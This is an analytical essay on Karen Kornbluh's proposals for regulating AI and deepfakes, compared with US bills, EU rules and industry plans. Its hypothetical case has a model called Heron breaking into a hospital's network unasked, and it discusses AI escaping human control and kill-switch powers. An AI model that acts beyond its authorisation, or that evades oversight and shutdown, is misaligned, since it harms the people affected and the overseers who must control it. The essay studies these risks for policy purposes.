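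The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, extends the duties to the companies that make the tools. Providers of generative AI must mark its output in a form that software can read, and those who use it to make a deepfake must disclose this, with lighter requirements for art and satire. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the start date, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed giving generators already on the market until February 2027 to add the marks. Even the original date was only three months before the 2026 US midterms.

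Labelling laws also exist outside democracies. China has required both visible and hidden labels on AI-generated content since September 2025. Voters can use a system that traces a video to its maker, but so can censors, which is a good reason to let people sign a file without revealing their names.

### Can democracies act together?

Kornbluh's interest in joint rules goes back to her time as ambassador to the OECD. In 2011 its members adopted non-binding internet policymaking principles that supported the free flow of information, voluntary codes of conduct and limits on the liability of companies that carry other people's content. Civil society advisers refused to endorse an early version, partly because they feared it would push internet companies into policing copyright. Her 2020 roadmap kept the negotiated codes but added a regulator to enforce them.

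The GMF's 2023 paper *The New American Foreign Policy of Technology*, published while Kornbluh ran its programme on technology and democracy, treated the subject as a job for US diplomats. In her May 2026 Financial Times column, *How to close AI's accountability loophole*, Kornbluh counts the 2023 Bletchley Park agreement among governments' "first steps" on AI. Under that agreement, 28 countries, including China, agreed to cooperate on the risks of the most advanced models. The column then describes how momentum shifted in the United States.

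Kornbluh (2026) argues in *Democracy should have the keys* that "no democracy can do this alone" because the companies operate everywhere. She adds that in her experience international efforts "go nowhere without U.S. backing", and that a few tech titans have captured Washington. If all three claims are right, other democracies can do little until American politics changes. She is writing about power over AI in general and doesn't set out a transatlantic plan for labels.

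That may be too pessimistic. The Digital Services Act applies to American platforms without Washington's support. But companies can confine a feature to Europe or withdraw a service. In October 2025, EU rules took effect that require political ads to disclose their sponsors and limit how they can be targeted. Google and Meta responded by no longer selling political ads there. The rules resemble the Honest Ads Act and the targeting limits that Kornbluh and Goodman supported. If the United States had adopted them too, the companies would have found it much harder to withdraw.

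The larger obstacle is that the United States and Europe disagree about speech and have opposing commercial interests. American courts are wary even of compulsory labels. In August 2025, in a case brought by the maker of the Harris parody, a federal judge struck down two California laws on election deepfakes, one because it conflicted with Section 230 and the other under the First Amendment. Most of the largest platforms are American, so European fines fall mainly on American companies, which gives the US government a reason to treat Europe's rules as a trade barrier.

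Kornbluh usually proposes regulating practices instead of content. The European Commission's first fine under the Digital Services Act, €120 million against X in December 2025, was a fair test of this approach. The Commission objected to misleading verification badges, a poor ad archive and obstacles to researchers, all practices that Kornbluh and Goodman wanted to change. It did not order X to delete any posts, but US officials still called the fine censorship. Later that month the State Department barred Thierry Breton, the former commissioner who had championed the law, and four campaigners against online hate and disinformation from entering the country.

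Deepfakes may be one of the few subjects on which governments can still cooperate. In June 2026 the Trump administration opposed global AI standards but was discussing whether to coordinate with other countries on "real-world harms", according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on 'real-world harms'* (2026). Jacob Helberg, a State Department official, included deepfakes among those harms and said the administration had not yet decided how to proceed.

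## What rules does she now want for AI companies?

Kornbluh's writing in 2026 is about a different danger. In November she started a newsletter, and *AI Accountability Project* gives its subject as "the new political economy of AI". Neither of the first two posts deals with election deepfakes, though the launch post includes "the content people see and believe" in a list of things AI companies increasingly control. The post of 30 November is about chatbots that help people plan attacks, AI systems that slip out of human control, and a government that lets the companies write their own rules. In 2022 she was still proposing a voluntary code for platforms, but she now wants Congress to write binding duties into law and let citizens sue when companies break them.

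### The accountability loophole

Kornbluh called AI an "accountability-free zone" in her Financial Times column in late May, days after the White House scrapped an executive order that would have standardised safety tests on advanced models before release. The law holds people responsible for the harm they do, but that responsibility doesn't automatically carry over when software takes over their work. A doctor who gives bad advice can be sued for malpractice and lose their licence, but a chatbot that gives the same advice has no licence to revoke. A government office can use an error-prone system to refuse someone benefits, and the applicant may have no right to an explanation or to appeal to a human. In one lawsuit against OpenAI, which denies the claims, the court has to decide whether a chatbot is a product.

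Kornbluh argues that without public standards, the companies moving fastest decide which harms everyone else puts up with, and competition rewards those that cut corners. Her example is Anthropic, which in February softened a policy of guaranteeing safety measures before release. The company said that without rules for everyone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. That explanation was self-serving, but it is also consistent with Kornbluh's argument.

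She also describes how hard the industry has fought state rules. The venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and its allies put more than $100 million into political spending against these rules, including over $3 million to defeat a congressional candidate who co-wrote New York's law on AI safety plans. Colorado weakened its law on AI in decisions about jobs and housing after the US Justice Department joined a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI.

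### Tech exceptionalism

In the newsletter's launch post, Kornbluh uses the term "tech exceptionalism" for technology companies' habit of escaping old duties by claiming to be a new kind of thing. Uber said it wasn't employing drivers, Airbnb said it wasn't a hotel, and platforms said they weren't publishers. She argues that a handful of firms control the chips, cloud services, models and apps, and that their incentives differ from the public interest. She adds that every layer of communications, from the network to the content, once carried duties to the public. She therefore wants legislators to look at what an AI product does, ask how the law has handled similar things, and update those rules.

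The history is more mixed than that. California passed a law that would have made Uber's drivers employees, but in 2020 the state's voters exempted ride-hailing companies from it, after Uber and other firms spent about $200 million on the campaign. Kornbluh wants democratic choice to set the terms, and in this case voters chose the exemption. New York City, by contrast, eventually enforced its housing rules against Airbnb hosts, and most of the short-term listings disappeared. Her case for acting early is stronger for AI than it was for Airbnb, because a city can recover from a few years of illegal hotels, while some of the harms she fears from AI would be permanent.

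Her claim about communications holds for telephone companies, which had to carry everyone's calls, and for broadcasters, which use public airwaves under licence. It is weaker for content. Newspapers' standards were mostly custom, backed by the threat of libel suits, and in 1974 the Supreme Court ruled that Florida could not make newspapers print replies from candidates they had attacked. Some of the old reasons for regulation also don't apply to AI. Broadcasters owed public duties partly because frequencies were scarce, but no such scarcity limits who can offer a chatbot.

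The analogy is weakest for the dangers that now worry her most. In her second post, Kornbluh cites a test by the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress. Its staff pretended to be planning attacks and asked four leading chatbots for help. In each case, they got usable plans for a bombing and for sabotaging the electricity grid in under 12 hours. As she reports it, the test doesn't show how much the chatbots added to what a determined attacker could find elsewhere. She also cites the evaluator METR, which found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, mostly because AI was doing more of the work. This brings the companies closer to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors.

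Rules for doctors can be adapted to a chatbot that gives medical advice, but no older industry had products that designed their own successors. For the risks this creates, Kornbluh borrows from the rules for nuclear power, drugs and germ laboratories, which resemble AI in how dangerous they are but in little else. A drug company tests a pill against a stated disease, whereas a general-purpose model has no stated use and evaluators are still working out what to measure. Kornbluh partly concedes this. In her column she admits that rules written for humans cannot easily bind AI, and in her second post she calls for "a new approach". This is consistent with her complaint, which is about companies that treat being new as a reason to be exempt, but somebody still has to invent much of the rulebook.

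### Why an ordinary agency won't do

Congress has usually handled a new industry by passing a broad law and leaving an expert agency to work out the details. Brookings' *The empty national AI policy framework* argues for doing so again, citing railroads and atomic power as technologies that required institutions with authority and expertise. Both precedents have flaws. Congress created the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1887 to control the railroads, but critics long accused it of protecting them from competition. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission approved no new reactor for construction from its early years until 2012, though weak demand and high costs were a large part of the reason.

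Kornbluh accepts that agencies are slow and that they can end up serving the industries they regulate. In May she treated these flaws as reasons to modernise regulation. By November she also cited two Supreme Court rulings. In 2024 the Court told judges to stop deferring to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law, and by her account it has also allowed the president to fire the heads of most independent agencies at will. If Congress ordered an agency to keep AI "reasonably safe", a company could challenge the agency's interpretation in court, and the judge would no longer have to defer to it. A president who disliked that interpretation could replace the agency's heads.

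Kornbluh criticises the testing done by the government's existing AI testing centre as secret, voluntary and not rigorous enough. The centre sits inside the Commerce Department and has changed its name twice. Its budget is about $10 million a year, compared with the $2.1 billion that the Food and Drug Administration spends overseeing drugs. But a White House group called the SI Force has given the leading developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) in *The strongest AI bills yet*.

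### The six parts of the plan

Kornbluh wants as much as possible written into the statute itself, starting with clear obligations on companies. She credits Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar with proposing a ban on recursive self-improvement. Beyond the part she mentions, their bill would permanently prohibit superintelligence and pause the most advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had issued safety rules, with prison terms of up to 20 years for some violations, according to Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*.

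Kornbluh takes the duty to keep a working off switch from Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican. Their bill would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown, according to Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). California's governor, Gavin Newsom, released recommendations in November that would give his state a similar emergency power. They would also let the state cap recursive self-improvement, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom Unveils Plan for Emergency AI Shutdown Powers and Mandatory Safety Standards* (2026). Kornbluh lists a ban from one proposal and shutdown powers from others without saying how they would fit together, or whether federal or state officials would prevail if they disagreed about a model. She adds that companies could be required to verify their customers'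 identities, as banks do, and to test dangerous models in sealed environments, as laboratories do with deadly pathogens.

The second part shifts the burden of proof to AI developers. They would have to show that a model met safety standards, much as a drug company has to show that a new drug is safe before selling it, and independent testers would check the result. Her main source is the SAFE AI Act of Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy. She writes that under the outline they published in November, government-assigned testers would check models before release or broad internal use. The check before internal use matters because a company can use an unreleased model to help build the next one. Under Newsom's plan, state-licensed auditors would also continuously oversee the largest labs.

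Kornbluh turns to a framework by Senator Mark Kelly for deciding what counts as a safe model. It would have NIST, the national laboratories and the defence, intelligence and health agencies sort AI hazards, including weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, into levels and set safeguards for each level. Laboratories already use such levels for germs, with stricter containment for more dangerous ones. Kelly would give the agencies six months, which is quick for a field where evaluators disagree about what to measure, and the agencies all answer to the president.

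The fourth part is a new agency with a clear safety mandate. Adam Hamilton, the senator-elect from Kansas, wants to model it on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Kornbluh would give it its own source of money, as Senator Elizabeth Warren insisted on for the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. The bureau draws its budget from the Federal Reserve so that Congress can't withhold its funding each year. This arrangement protects an agency more from Congress than from the president. In February 2025 Russell Vought, whom Trump had put in charge of the bureau, asked the Federal Reserve for no money for the next quarter.

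Kornbluh takes her better safeguard from hazardous-waste law. In 1984 Congress told the Environmental Protection Agency to decide how companies must treat dangerous waste before burying it, and set deadlines. If the agency missed the final deadline for a type of waste, the law banned burying that waste untreated, so industry also wanted the rules finished on time. Kornbluh doesn't say what should happen if an agency misses a deadline for AI rules, and the safeguard depends on that. Labs would press the agency to hurry if a missed deadline barred the release of the most dangerous models, but they would gain from delay if it merely left them with light duties. The safeguard also wouldn't prevent an agency from publishing a weak standard on time.

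If the agency does nothing, the fifth part lets others enforce the law. Citizens could sue, as they can under environmental statutes, but a plaintiff in federal court must show a concrete injury. Someone frightened by a model still in testing probably can't do that, though someone who fishes downstream of a factory often can. State attorneys general look more useful, because the children's online privacy law already lets them sue on their residents' behalf. The SAFE AI Act would also leave states free to pass stricter rules. Rep. Sara Jacobs calls the bill "a floor – not a ceiling" in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

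The last part is liability. According to Kornbluh, the SAFE AI Act would make developers pay for reasonably foreseeable injuries, with steeper penalties for wilful violations, and Kelly would hold companies liable for serious risks they knowingly hid. Breaking a safety rule could also count as evidence of negligence, so an injured person would not have to prove from scratch what a careful developer would have done. Representative Lori Trahan has a separate bill to make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to Wu's *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (2026).

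Kornbluh's plan sets a milder standard than the no-fault liability for nuclear operators that she praised in May, although Congress also capped what those operators can owe. Even a stricter rule would deter companies only up to a point. Noema's *Your AI breaks it you buy it* points out that if an AI system killed a million people, the damages would bankrupt its developer, so the company has no financial reason to care whether a disaster would be that bad or worse. Lawsuits therefore can't replace checks before release for the harms that most worry her.

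### One model under the scheme

Suppose a large American lab trains a model called Heron that is unusually good at finding flaws in software. Under Kelly's levels, Heron would count as a serious cyberattack hazard, so the lab would have to test it in a sealed environment before its own engineers could use it widely. If testers found that Heron could break into a power station's control systems, the lab would have to keep it in that environment until it showed that its safeguards prevent such attacks. The government would not have to prove that anyone would use Heron this way.

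The lab adds safeguards, passes the second test and sells access to customers whose identities it has checked. Three months later, a copy of Heron working for one of these customers breaks into a hospital's network, though nobody asked it to. The lab must report the incident, and an official can order the lab to switch Heron off. The hospital sues, arguing that the testers' first findings made such an attack foreseeable. If the lab had skipped a required safeguard, the hospital could use that as evidence of negligence. If the federal agency ignored the case, a state attorney general could take it up.

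The scheme would work much less well if the lab had published Heron's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. People could then run the model on their own computers, and the developer's off switch wouldn't work on those copies. The rules would also do little about a foreign developer that never sold its model in the United States. Kornbluh doesn't address either case in the plan. Under a strict reading, a company required to keep a working off switch couldn't publish the weights of its most powerful models.

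### The bills and the rival plans

Advocacy groups already agreed on much of what Kornbluh wants. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) published a letter to Senate leaders. Its signatories, including Consumer Reports and Common Cause, asked for binding standards set by the government, mandatory independent audits and federal minimum rules that states could exceed.

By early December Congress had three serious bills on frontier AI (the most advanced models). Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest. Its sponsors released a draft on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service, two days after Kornbluh's post. The bill would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the Commerce Secretary block a release. It would also let the government's testing centre limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities, in effect allowing the centre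 to ban fully automated AI research. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model is released and rely on independent organisations for testing. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act also uses independent testers but sets no binding federal safety standards.

None of the three would override stronger state laws. This differs sharply from the original FRONTIER Act in July, which was meant to set uniform national standards and avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

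All three bills would put the new regulator in the Commerce Department. Kornbluh criticises the placement of the existing testing centre there, so on this point she is asking for more than any of the bills offers. Under the SAFE AI Act, the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once, but Hashim and colleagues note that most of the other measures would take 18 months to start. Any bill that hasn't passed by early January will lapse with the current Congress, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in a Congress that Democrats control.

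Companies have also written proposals, including a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress and that leaked in October. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argued that the bill might make it legally harder than it is today to stop the release of a dangerous model. According to The Next Web, the government could have blocked a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Kornbluh would put the burden on the developer instead.

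Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, moved closer to her position in November with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the labs and government power to block risky training. He also wanted labs to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, but he opposed a general pause.

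David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in December. People who make this charge usually mean that big companies want rules their smaller rivals can't afford to follow. Kornbluh fears capture too, which is why she wants to limit the regulator's discretion and let outsiders sue. Sacks's charge doesn't fit her plan well, since a company seeking protection is unlikely to ask for lawsuits from citizens and 50 state attorneys general. The cost of audits is a fairer concern. The original FRONTIER Act addressed it by scaling requirements to the developer's size, whereas Newsom's baseline standards would apply to every AI company.

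Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan had earlier found that most election deepfakes added little to what cheaper methods could do. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), they and Rishi Bommasani argue that AI is transformative but that human and organisational change will set the pace of its effects. Their emphasis differs from Kornbluh's, as they call societal resilience the most neglected defence. If they are right about the pace, an 18-month delay is less alarming than it looks beside METR's figures. Resilience would also help where Kornbluh's rules don't apply. A hospital that had fixed its software would be safer from Heron and from a foreign model that no American tester had seen. Kornbluh took this approach herself in the *Civic Information Handbook*, where she advised election offices and doctors on how to get accurate information to the public. Her plan for AI has no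 equivalent advice for hospitals or power companies.
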